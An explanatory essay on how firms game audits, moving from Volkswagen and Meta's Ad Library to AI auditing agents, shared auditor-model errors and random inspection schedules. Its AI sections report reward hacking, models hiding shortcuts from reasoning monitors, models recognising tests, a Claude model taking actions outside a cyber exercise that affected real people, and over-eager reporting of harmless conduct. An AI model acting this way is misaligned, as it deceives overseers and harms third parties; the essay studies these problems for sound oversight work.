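The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars in ordinary driving. The engineers fitted the cars with portable equipment and drove them on five Californian routes that covered highways, cities and hills (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). They also drove one car almost 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State.

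On the road, one car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted NOx, depending on the route, and another emitted 5 to 20 times. Both had passed the standard test in the California regulator's laboratory. A third car met the limit on most routes but emitted about ten times the limit in the hills.

Thompson and colleagues had checked the cars for faults and found none. Cold engines could not explain the results either, because the road tests started with warm engines, which normally emit less. The worst car emitted more NOx while cleaning its soot filter, but the increase was at most about 90 percent, far too little to explain a factor of 15. The report did not name the manufacturers and limited its conclusions to the three cars. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two worst cars as Volkswagens.

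These measurements showed that something was wrong, but regulators took another year and a half to learn what it was. The California regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked the company increasingly specific questions and tested cars themselves. Volkswagen employees used data and presentations to blame the results on innocent mechanical problems. The EPA issued a notice of violation in September 2015 for cars with two-litre engines and a second in November for some recent models with three-litre engines. The regulators had still found only part of the cheating. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company then admitted that all its three-litre diesels sold in the United States since 2009 had the software.

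Volkswagen pleaded guilty in March 2017 to conspiracy, to obstructing justice by destroying documents, and to importing cars by means of false statements, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions* (2017). The plea settled the company's guilt but not that of individual employees. Prosecutors charged six of them when announcing the plea agreement, but an indictment is only an accusation.

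### Would a screen have caught it?

Software that analysed laboratory results, however sophisticated, would have passed every one of these cars because the results were excellent. The two Volkswagens that the university tested emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams of NOx per kilometre in the laboratory. On the long drive, one of them averaged 0.26 grams, about six times the limit. A spreadsheet could have flagged that difference, but the regulators didn't have the road measurement.

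A screen based on road measurements would also have flagged cars that did not cheat. The ICCT has pointed out that diesel vehicles in general emit more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. Possible reasons include engine calibration, broken equipment, poor maintenance, tampering by owners and weaknesses in the test, as well as deliberate cheating.

The choice of cut-off therefore matters. A screen that flagged any car emitting more than five times the limit on at least one route would flag all three of the university's cars, including the one that was not a Volkswagen. If it flagged only cars that reached five times the limit on every route, it would flag just the two Volkswagens. But a regulator could hardly have known in advance that the second rule was better, and a company that knew the rule could pass by keeping emissions low on one kind of route.

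A recent court case shows how hard it is to get from a suspicious gap to a finding of cheating. Motorists in Britain sued Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan over alleged test-cheating devices. In July 2026 the High Court in London rejected most of the main allegations after a trial that examined 20 sample cars, according to *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak* in the Norwegian engineering publication Teknisk Ukeblad. But Gulf News' *Major carmakers escape most dieselgate claims in UK trial* mentions limited breaches, for which the court may still award compensation.

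After the Volkswagen scandal, US regulators changed what they measured. A week after the first notice, the EPA announced that it would screen for defeat devices. Volkswagen's civil settlement also required the company to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed it.

### Meta and the searches regulators make

Meta's Ad Library is a website where anyone can search advertisements on Facebook and Instagram by keyword. In 2024 Japanese regulators were using it to look for scams such as fake celebrity endorsements. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify the identity of every advertiser. It estimated that doing this worldwide would cost about $2 billion and up to 4.8 percent of its revenue.

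In December 2025, Reuters reported how Meta responded to regulators searching its ad library for scams, in a series reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In internal documents, Meta called these searches a "simple test" of how well it was tackling scams. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan searched for most often in the library, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted ads that looked fraudulent. One stated aim was to make such ads "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. A later memo recorded that fewer than 100 had been found in a week, and none in the last four days. A Japanese legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the verification rule.

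Meta then used the method in other countries. According to the full Reuters story in Carrier Management (2025), staff compiled long lists of keywords for each country to "mimic what regulators may search for". The company also made library searches show only active ads by default, which hid scams it had already blocked. Each search triggered a new check of the ads it returned, which gave Meta another chance to remove a scam its filters had missed.

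Meta says there is nothing misleading about this. The ads it removed from the library also disappeared from Facebook and Instagram, so users stopped seeing them too. That is an important difference from Volkswagen, whose cars passed the test but were no cleaner on the road. Some of what Meta did was real compliance, and Reuters reports that it also made a wider effort to remove scam ads in Japan at the same time. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) leave this out of *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, where they write that Meta scrubbed the search results instead of filtering scams systematically.

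Meta's spokesperson also said in its defence that fewer scams in the library mean fewer scams on the platform. That would follow if the company had removed scams without regard to who might search for them. But suppose 100,000 scam ads are running, and regulators' usual searches turn up 2,000 of them. If Meta deletes only those 2,000, the same searches will find none, although the number of scams has fallen by just 2 percent.

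Meta also reports that users' complaints about scams fell by 50 percent in a year. This is better evidence of improvement, since complaints come from people who saw an ad and not from the searches Meta was imitating. The figure is still Meta's own, and people may complain less if they think nobody will act. A 2023 internal document estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent of valid reports about scammers who messaged users.

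### Automating the wrong search

Automating the Japanese regulators' simple keyword search would not have helped. Repeating the same search every hour would have produced the same clean results and given Meta more searches to learn from. Reuters found out what was happening from internal documents it obtained.

Other evidence indicated that scams on Meta's platforms were a serious problem. Singapore's police reported in February 2024 that more than 90 percent of social media fraud cases in which people lost money involved Facebook or Instagram. A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54 percent of payment-related scam losses in 2023. These figures come from victims, so Meta could not change them by deleting search results. Japanese officials could have used software to track such figures and learned not to trust a clean search, although they would not have learned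 why it was clean.

Meta also had a much better measure of fraud than any regulator. Its systems estimated how likely each advertiser was to be committing fraud. The company banned an advertiser only if the estimate reached 95 percent, and charged likely scammers below that level more for their ads. An automated auditor with access to these estimates could have counted the ads that Meta considered probably fraudulent. But if regulators began to use the estimates this way, Meta would have a reason to lower them, as German banks did when their own risk estimates determined how much capital they had to hold.

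Godinot and colleagues calculate the fewest answers a company would have to change to pass a test it recognises. Suppose a regulator sends a bank's lending agents 400 invented applications, half from each of two groups, and the difference in approval rates is one percentage point above the allowed limit. Changing one answer moves its group's rate by half a point, so the bank could pass by changing two answers.

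### What made Meta change its conduct

Meta made larger concessions to Taiwan than to Japan. In 2023 Taiwan passed a law requiring platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. Regulators gave Meta the extra time it asked for but were not satisfied with the results. In 2024 they extended the requirement to all advertisers and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's profit in Taiwan, and Meta verified advertisers before the deadlines.

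Taiwan's digital ministry says investment scam ads then fell by 96 percent and ads that impersonated someone by 94 percent. The ministry also runs its own AI system that scans ads on Meta's platform and a website where citizens report fraud, so it is hard to tell how much each measure contributed. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately cut scam ads by up to 29 percent in the markets that required it, which suggests that verification alone did not produce the ministry's figures. The ministry's figures also cover only particular kinds of scam, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable.

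Some of the improvement left other countries worse off. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its systems showed the same ads more often elsewhere, and the company recovered much of the lost revenue. A national monitoring tool such as Taiwan's AI scanner would record this as a success because it counts only ads visible in Taiwan. Regulators of AI could make the same mistake if a provider corrected a fault only in the version it sold in one country.

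The size of the fine seems to account for much of the difference. Reuters describes an internal estimate that Meta might face up to 1 billion dollars in penalties for scam ads. According to another document, the company earned 3.5 billion dollars every six months from only the scam ads that carried the most legal risk. At that rate, it would earn back the whole penalty in less than two months. The same document states that Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent, though the company denies this is its policy.

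Large penalties do not always deter companies, however. Volkswagen's criminal and civil penalties in the January 2017 agreement came to about 7,300 dollars for each car with the software, and by July 2026 the scandal had cost it more than 32 billion euros worldwide, according to Teknisk Ukeblad. The company very likely would not have gone ahead if it had expected to pay this much. The people involved probably thought exposure was unlikely, and the software did go undetected for most of a decade.

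### Four years of risk assessments

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act by failing to protect users from scam ads. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) criticises Meta's yearly risk assessments. Meta had identified the risk, but it remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual reports. The Commission also believes that Meta did too little to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk.

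The Commission has not yet made a decision, and Meta can still respond. Meta told the Associated Press that it "firmly" rejects the findings and that it had removed 159 million ads in the past year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). The number of removals is weak evidence by itself, because it would also rise if scammers posted more ads. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

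The announcement does not mention the Ad Library searches, so it neither confirms nor refutes Reuters' account of them. An automated audit of Meta's reports could easily have checked that Meta filed an assessment every year and that each one mentioned scams. But to find that the assessments were inadequate, the Commission used public evidence, Meta's answers to its questions, and complaints that came through the Irish, Czech and Austrian authorities. The Commission had opened its investigation in April 2024.

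### Weaker evidence from platforms' data

Other cases show gaps in what platforms disclose, but not that a company created the gaps to pass a test.

Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must give reasons when they remove or restrict content, and an EU database collects these statements. Burnat and Davidson cite an audit of the database by Trujillo and co-authors (2025), which found inconsistencies in how platforms reported their decisions. The audit did not establish whether anyone meant to mislead. Two platforms could enter the same kind of decision differently because they read the form differently. Software is good at finding such inconsistencies in large numbers of entries, but someone would still have to ask the platforms to explain them.

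Researchers have also had trouble getting data from platforms. Burnat and Davidson write that restrictions at X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta prevent independent checking of parts of the platforms. Godinot and colleagues describe projects in which a platform repeatedly delayed the data it had promised, and others in which the data contained errors that undermined published research. They also report that Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a study of political polarisation on the platform in 2020.

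These cases are weak evidence of gaming, because a platform may have honest reasons for limiting access, such as protecting users' privacy, and companies make unintentional errors in their data. They matter more as a warning about automated audits that depend on the same data. A program given a faulty data set could produce a precise but wrong answer, and might do so for every platform it checked.

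### How common is this?

A regulator cannot tell from the exposed cases how many companies behave this way. Suppose only two companies in an industry have been caught. There were probably about four offenders if half of all offenders get caught, but about 40 if one in twenty does. Volkswagen's and Meta's records are equally consistent with either rate.

The cases that come to light are probably not typical. Outsiders could drive Volkswagen's cars and measure their emissions without the company's cooperation. Meta's staff described what they were doing in documents that eventually reached reporters. A small company that quietly adjusts an AI system before an audit may leave neither kind of evidence, and customers who see only their own results may never notice.

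Public records are also likely to miss companies that responded to a test by improving. If another carmaker studied the same published drive cycle and built an engine that was clean both in the laboratory and on the road, investigators had nothing to expose. A list of scandals therefore leaves out undetected cheats and most of the companies that a test made more honest, and nobody can tell from the scandals alone which group is larger.

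## How well does an AI auditor find faults in another AI?

An AI auditor usually has to find a fault by questioning the system, whereas engineers exposed Volkswagen by driving its cars and reporters learned of Meta's ad deletions from internal documents. In experiments, AI auditors have found many of the faults that researchers planted, but most single attempts to work out the cause of a well-hidden fault failed. Results on real systems are harder to interpret. The auditor may share the audited system's blind spots, and training can teach a model to pass an audit even if no one at the firm intends it.

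### From a concern to a report

An *auditing agent* is an AI model that investigates another AI system, the *target*. If a regulator worries that the bank's lending agents discourage older people from borrowing, the auditing agent writes scenarios to test this, such as a 63-year-old who wants a loan for a new roof, and plays the applicant. If the lending agent suggests talking it over with family first, the auditing agent can ask why, or repeat the conversation as a 35-year-old. A *judge*, usually another AI model, reads the transcripts and scores each one against written criteria. For instance, it might rate how strongly the lending agent discouraged the applicant from 1 to 10. The auditing agent compiles a report with the worst transcripts, and an examiner decides what to do about them.

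Paired applications put the same question to a system many times. An auditing agent can instead follow up on an odd answer, so it may find problems that nobody thought to test for. But the agent may ask different questions on each run, and the judge has to interpret free text instead of counting refusals.

An auditing agent is more likely to find a rare fault if it holds more conversations. If the lending agents discourage an older applicant in one conversation out of 200, 20 conversations have about a 10 percent chance of including an example, and 500 have a 92 percent chance. More conversations don't help if the fault appears only in circumstances the auditing agent never tries, such as when the applicant mentions a pension from abroad.

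An examiner can check a fault that an AI auditor reports by repeating the conversation. A missed fault leaves no transcript to repeat, so researchers plant faults themselves to measure how many the auditor misses.

### Planted faults

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which Anthropic researchers published in July 2025, tests three agents in this way. Anthropic developed the agents while testing Claude Opus 4 before its release, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*.

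One agent holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and looks for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours. Ten cases is a small sample, so the true detection rate for behaviours like these could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 93 percent. The agent also found a behaviour in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, a tendency to drift into blissful spiritual talk in long conversations.

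Another agent builds tests for behaviours that researchers name, and 88 percent of its tests measured what they were supposed to. That rate is useful for a first draft. But if a regulator used 100 such tests without checking them, about 12 would measure something else, and a firm could fail one of those without having done anything wrong.

The investigator agent had the hardest job, finding out what was wrong with a model and why. It could chat with the model, analyse data and use tools for examining the model's internal workings. The researchers had trained the model to do whatever it believed its automatic graders favoured, even where the graders were mistaken. The agent identified this root cause in only 10 to 13 percent of runs. The rate rose to 42 percent when another agent pooled the findings of many runs, according to Maxim AI's *When AI Snitches*.

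Pooling helps less than one might expect. Ten independent runs, each with a 13 percent chance of success, would include at least one right answer about three times in four, but the pooling agent must then recognise it among the wrong ones. In an earlier version of the game with human auditors, three of four teams found the hidden objective, though they had up to three days. Four teams are too few for a precise comparison, but people clearly did better in 2025 than a single run of the agent. Both auditors and targets have since become more capable, so success rates may have risen or fallen.

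The way researchers plant a fault also affects how easy it is to find. Anthropic later released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, that they do not disclose when asked. An auditing agent had more success with models that had learned the behaviour from invented documents than with those that had learned it from demonstrations. Stronger training against disclosure also made the audits harder. Detection rates for planted faults may therefore not hold for faults that arise by accident, which could be easier or harder to find.

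AuditBench also compared the tools an auditing agent might use. Some tools that worked well by themselves did not help the agent, which did best with tools that only exchange messages with the target. That is fairly good news for a regulator without access to a model's internals.

An agent's success rate on faulty models does not measure how often it would wrongly flag a sound one. If most deployments comply, that false alarm rate matters to a regulator at least as much as the detection rate.

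Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released as open source in October 2025, still leaves much of the interpretation to people. A researcher describes scenarios in ordinary language, one model acts them out with the target, and a judge model scores the transcripts. Anthropic first tried it with 111 scenarios on 14 models. Because nobody had planted faults in these models, Anthropic could compare their scores but could not calculate what share of faults Petri detects.

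The researchers looked more closely at cases where a model reported wrongdoing at the fictional company it worked for. Some models did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. A high score for reporting wrongdoing could therefore mean that a model is concerned about harm or just that it is following a familiar kind of story. Researchers had to vary the scenario to find out which.

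### A search through 481 million transcripts

An auditor can also read records of what AI systems have done. In 2026 Anthropic searched for cases where its Claude models had broken into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and led it to three incidents. To save time, the company had an AI agent do the search, and the agent missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. These transcripts also came from tests with internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

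The agent missed the fourth incident because the search never reached it. A regulator could make the same mistake if a bank sent the regulator's software the logs of four lending products and forgot the fifth. A better judge would not have helped in either case. An outside request helped Anthropic by making people go through the material again for another purpose.

The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent. Claude reviewed these and identified the same four incidents as serious, and no others. Whatever its error rate, the AI auditor made a search of this size practical, since reviewing the flagged transcripts at five minutes each would have taken one person more than 400 years of full-time work.

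It is hard to say how many incidents the second search might have missed. It found the four known ones again, which is some reassurance, but a scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. The known cases may also have shaped what the company looked for, and the reviewer was a Claude model reading about the conduct of other Claude models.

### Errors that auditor and auditee share

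Two models can make the same mistakes because they were trained on much of the same text, or by the same developer with the same methods. Suppose the bank's lending agents treat a career break as a sign of unreliability, which counts against many mothers. An auditor built on the same underlying model may accept the agents' explanation. It may also fail to compare applicants who differ only in whether they took a break.

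A second auditor adds less when it tends to miss the same faults as the first. Suppose two auditors each miss 20 percent of faults. If their errors are independent, 4 percent of faults get past both, but if the second auditor misses 60 percent of the faults that the first missed, 12 percent do.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and co-authors measured how often more than 350 models made the same mistakes on questions with known answers. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, they would do so a third of the time by chance. Models from the same developer shared more errors, which is a reason to choose an auditor built on another company's model. But the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different developers,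 so changing the supplier may help less as models improve.

*Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, by Shashwat Goel and co-authors, also from 2025, found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Both studies are good evidence that shared errors exist and affect judging. Neither measured audits for unlawful conduct, so the size of the effect in those audits is uncertain.

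The auditor and the AI it audits often come from the same developer. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents working inside AI companies, and that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risks from Claude. It is sensible for a developer to use its own model, because that model may be the most capable one available and using it keeps secrets inside the company. But the model's agreement with its developer adds less assurance than an outsider's would.

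Errors that the auditor shares with the audited model do the least damage where the result is a count. Any model can count rejections correctly, even one biased against career breaks, so a comparison of rejection rates does not depend on the auditor's judgment once someone has chosen which applicants to compare. People can contribute most to that choice. Human examiners have blind spots too, but probably different ones from the model's, and a rejected applicant may know of a problem that both have missed.

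### Passing a screen without meaning to

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to beat a test. The way developers train an AI model can lead it to pass a test it should fail, even if nobody decided to cheat.

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that scored well. This favours anything that raises the score, whether or not the developer intended it. A model given a programming task might write code that recognises the grader's test cases and returns the expected answers without solving the problem. Researchers call such shortcuts *reward hacking*.

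Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer or an auditor can search this text for signs of a shortcut. Suppose that in training an honest solution earns 7 points on average and a shortcut earns 10, but the grader takes off 6 points if the model mentions the shortcut in its reasoning. The model then earns only 4 points for a shortcut it mentions, less than for an honest solution, but still earns 10 for one it doesn't mention. Training will therefore make mentions of shortcuts rarer, but not necessarily the shortcuts themselves.

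Google found this pattern in one of its training runs, where a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally affected the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) give this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

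Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that the run was small and did not contribute to any released model. During training, signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26 percent. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in discussion. The comparison is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26 percent rise, since models may find more shortcuts as training goes on anyway.

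If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 percent, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have mentioned 89 of the 100 in its reasoning at the start and 80 of the 126 at the end. A screen that counted only mentioned shortcuts would have recorded an improvement of about 10 percent, even though the model was taking more shortcuts, and one that counted suspicious words would have recorded an improvement of 61 percent.

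A lending company could easily repeat Google's mistake with good intentions. Suppose its lawyers want the agents never to consider an applicant's ethnic origin, and its engineers add a penalty whenever the written reasoning mentions it. The agents may learn to leave it out of the text but keep refusing the same people, perhaps because of their postcodes. An auditor that searched the logs for mentions of ethnicity would then find nothing wrong, but one that compared refusal rates between ethnic groups would still find the disparity, because the penalty didn't change those rates.

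Selection can have the same effect as training. Suppose a provider builds 20 equally discriminatory versions of a lending agent, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing the regulator's screen by luck. There is a 64 percent chance that at least one passes, and the provider will release that one. Nobody has tried to deceive the regulator, and the provider may believe it has fixed the discrimination.

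A provider that learns from an audit that its agents discourage older applicants ought to correct them, and retraining is the obvious way to do it. Retraining can fix the fault, but it can also teach the agents to pass the audit without fixing it, and a better score on the same audit doesn't show which happened. Similarly, Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that AI companies publish, which are meant to measure whether models behave as their developers intend.

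Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. In a UK AI Security Institute cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether improved training or recognition of the test explains the difference. Both organisations had far more expertise and better access than most regulators will have when a bank presents them with an improved score.

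### METR's review of a reassuring report

In its August report, Anthropic argues that its models pose a low risk of catastrophic harm. Part of the argument concerns *misalignment*, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has not noticed. It bases this on experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training processes, the specifics of the current models' training, and the results of an alignment assessment.

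The report describes such misalignment as only "somewhat unlikely" on the basis of two of these considerations, so its stronger conclusion depends on combining the arguments. That works well if they have different weaknesses. If each of three arguments would miss a serious fault 30 percent of the time for unrelated reasons, all three would miss it less than 3 percent of the time. If they all failed for the same reason, the figure would stay at 30 percent. Anthropic lists a possible shared weakness among the report's limitations, which is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

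In October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

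A clean result is strong evidence that a model has no serious fault only if the audit was likely to find one. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and the audit never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to about 1 percent if the audit catches 90 percent of such faults, but only to 6 percent if it catches 42 percent, the rate of the pooled investigator agent. Anyone who doesn't know the detection rate can't tell how much a clean result lowers the chance of a fault, and METR's criticism amounts to saying that Anthropic had not established that rate well enough.

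Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not repeat the company's tests. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

METR had much better access when it reviewed the report's section on AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low. But it considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. In both reviews, METR accepted the company's overall conclusion but doubted an important part of the case for it. A screen that recorded only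 "agrees" or "disagrees" would not have captured that doubt.

METR's main reason for reassurance, the models' limited capability, would not apply to most breaches that a regulator cares about. A model that lacks the unusual abilities it may need to cause a catastrophe can still turn down loan applicants on illegal grounds. A regulator that wants to know whether the bank's agents do this therefore has to rely on the audit.

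## Do random or changing audits stop firms from learning the criteria?

A firm can prepare for an audit if it knows when the audit will happen, what the auditor will measure, and that neither will change beforehand. A regulator can deny the firm each kind of knowledge separately, by auditing at random times, hiding the criteria, or revising them periodically.

If audits come at random times, a firm can't get away with behaving well only on audit days. The rule can stay public, so firms still know how to comply. The main cost is staff, since inspectors have to be available at irregular times. But random timing helps only if the firm cannot recognise the audit once it starts. Volkswagen's cars detected the laboratory test while it was running, so a surprise test of the same kind would not have exposed the cheating.

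Hiding the criteria stops a firm from improving only the features that count towards its score. It is also less fair, because a firm with a bad score cannot find out why or contest it. Revising the criteria periodically limits how long a firm can use what it has learned, but it makes the rules less predictable, and a firm that already complied may have to change its systems again. The regulator also needs staff and fresh data for each revision, and it can no longer easily compare scores from year to year.

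### Cleaner air on monitored days

Many US air-quality monitors measure particle pollution only one day in six, and the EPA publishes the dates before the year begins. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used daily satellite measurements to estimate pollution on the other five days. The data cover 1,193 monitoring sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013.

Pollution around these sites was 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Hardly anything else follows a six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule is the likely cause. The gap did not appear around sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 sites that mostly followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When a monitor closed, the gap there disappeared.

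The average conceals larger gaps where more was at stake. If a county's fine-particle level in the previous month had exceeded 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the annual limit at the time, the gap was over 7 percent. If the air had recently been clean, there was almost none. Suppose a county averages 14.5 micrograms on monitored days and 7 percent more on the rest. Its true average is about 15.3, so it breaks the limit but passes. (This assumes that particles near the ground vary as much as the satellite's measure, which covers the whole column of air.)

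The EPA penalises counties, not individual factories, for missing the limit, so local governments had a reason to help. They were 10 percent more likely to issue a pollution warning, which asks residents to drive less and save energy, on monitored days. That difference amounts to only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so warnings alone can hardly explain the gap. Zou also found large gaps more often in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which tend to run well below capacity and can more easily cut production for a day. This is only a correlation, and Zou did not identify any factory that did so.

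Zou doubts that the obvious remedy, a random schedule, would be practical, because staff had to fit and collect filters by hand and send them to a laboratory. If the EPA drew random dates for the whole year and gave them to local governments in advance, local polluters might learn them.

Measuring more often may work better. At sites that measured one day in three, the gap was under 0.3 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although some of these sites still showed signs of gaming. According to EPA figures from 1993, a site cost about $21,000 a year if it measured one day in six and $41,000 if it measured every day, so six times as many measurements cost about twice as much.

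The staffing problem is much smaller for automated audits of AI. Software can send invented loan applications to a bank's AI agents at any hour, for about the same price as on a fixed date. A regulator could therefore afford tests that are both frequent and randomly timed, at least until a result requires a person to investigate.

Random or changing audits don't help if the auditee can switch off the monitor. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 US pollution monitors, many of which local governments run themselves, for shutdowns that coincided with local pollution alerts. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. An AI provider that keeps its own logs could similarly stop logging on its worst days.

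### Fish sellers and their inspectors

Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake, an overfished species, every September, when the fish reproduce. In 2015 the national fisheries service let researchers set the inspection schedules for outdoor markets. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) describes the experiment, which covered 106 circuits, or groups of vendors who move together between markets on different days of the week.

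Inspectors visited 83 of the circuits, 39 on a fixed schedule and 44 on days that varied from week to week. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and paid a fine of $200, about two weeks' earnings. The researchers also sent mystery shoppers to try to buy hake.

Unpredictable visits reduced the share of stalls with hake for sale by 19 percentage points. Predictable visits reduced it by 6 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The difference between the two schedules was statistically significant. The likely reason is that vendors moved their illegal sales, since the same vendor was more likely to sell hake at a market where no inspector had come than at one where an inspector had. This comparison is weaker evidence because the fisheries service itself chose which markets to visit within each circuit.

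Vendors also learned something from each visit about how inspectors searched, even though the timing was random. Some kept the hake in a cooler at the back of the stall. Others put it on ice and claimed it was frozen fish from August, which inspectors tended to let pass. Many of these vendors told the mystery shoppers that it was fresh. By the end of the month, nearly 70 percent of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits were using one of these tricks. Some vendors in uninspected circuits within 10 kilometres of inspected ones did the same, apparently because the news had spread.

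Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak model two kinds of learning with opposing effects. Each visit leads a vendor to expect more visits, which discourages selling, but it also makes the vendor better at avoiding a fine. Suppose a day's hake sales earn $20, and an inspector comes one day in five. If the expected fine for selling openly is $40 a day, the vendor expects to lose $20. A trick that costs $2 a day and works 70 percent of the time cuts the expected fine to $12, so a vendor who has learned it expects to gain $6. If the inspector came two days in five, selling would lose money on average even with the trick, but the vendor would have learned the trick sooner.

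In the researchers' simulations, frequent visits were less effective than occasional ones at first but more effective in the long run. In the experiment, weekly visits reduced the share of stalls with hake by 16 percentage points and twice-weekly visits reduced it by only 7, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The paper's abstract describes frequent audits as less effective, but this result is too weak to support that claim.

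The experiment with fish sellers lasted only a month, and the mystery shoppers could record whether a stall had hake but not how much it sold. Unpredictable visits were harder to staff because inspectors had to be on call for longer. In Burnat and Davidson's 12-round benchmark, audits on a private schedule also caught firms that audits on a public schedule missed, but those simulated firms could not learn from an audit as the fish sellers did.

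This kind of learning matters more for an automated auditor because it can run tests often. If it queries a bank's agents every day, the provider has 365 chances a year to learn what the auditor's queries look like. The regulator could run one set of tests routinely and keep another, with a different style and source, for rare use. If a system did well on the routine tests and badly on the rare ones, the regulator would have good reason to suspect that the provider had learned the routine tests.

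### The cost of disclosing a score in Kenya

The effect of hiding the criteria is harder to test in the field, because a regulator seldom applies the same rule secretly to some people and openly to others. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested it in Kenya with a smartphone app that imitated lending apps, which decide how much credit to offer by analysing how people use their phones. The app paid participants up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed from their phone use that they had, for example, a high income. The researchers randomly varied how much participants knew about the rule behind the guess.

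Disclosing a standard scoring rule reduced its performance by 23 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for a rule designed to account for manipulation. The margins of error are about 12 and 8 percentage points, respectively, so the exact sizes of these losses are uncertain.

To design the second rule, the researchers had to measure how easily people could change each kind of behaviour. They paid participants for one behaviour at a time, such as 3 shillings for each text message sent that week. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), reports results from 1,557 people. Participants sent about 25 more texts a week for each US cent offered per text. Offering the same amount for each person called during working hours raised the number of people they called by only about 0.5.

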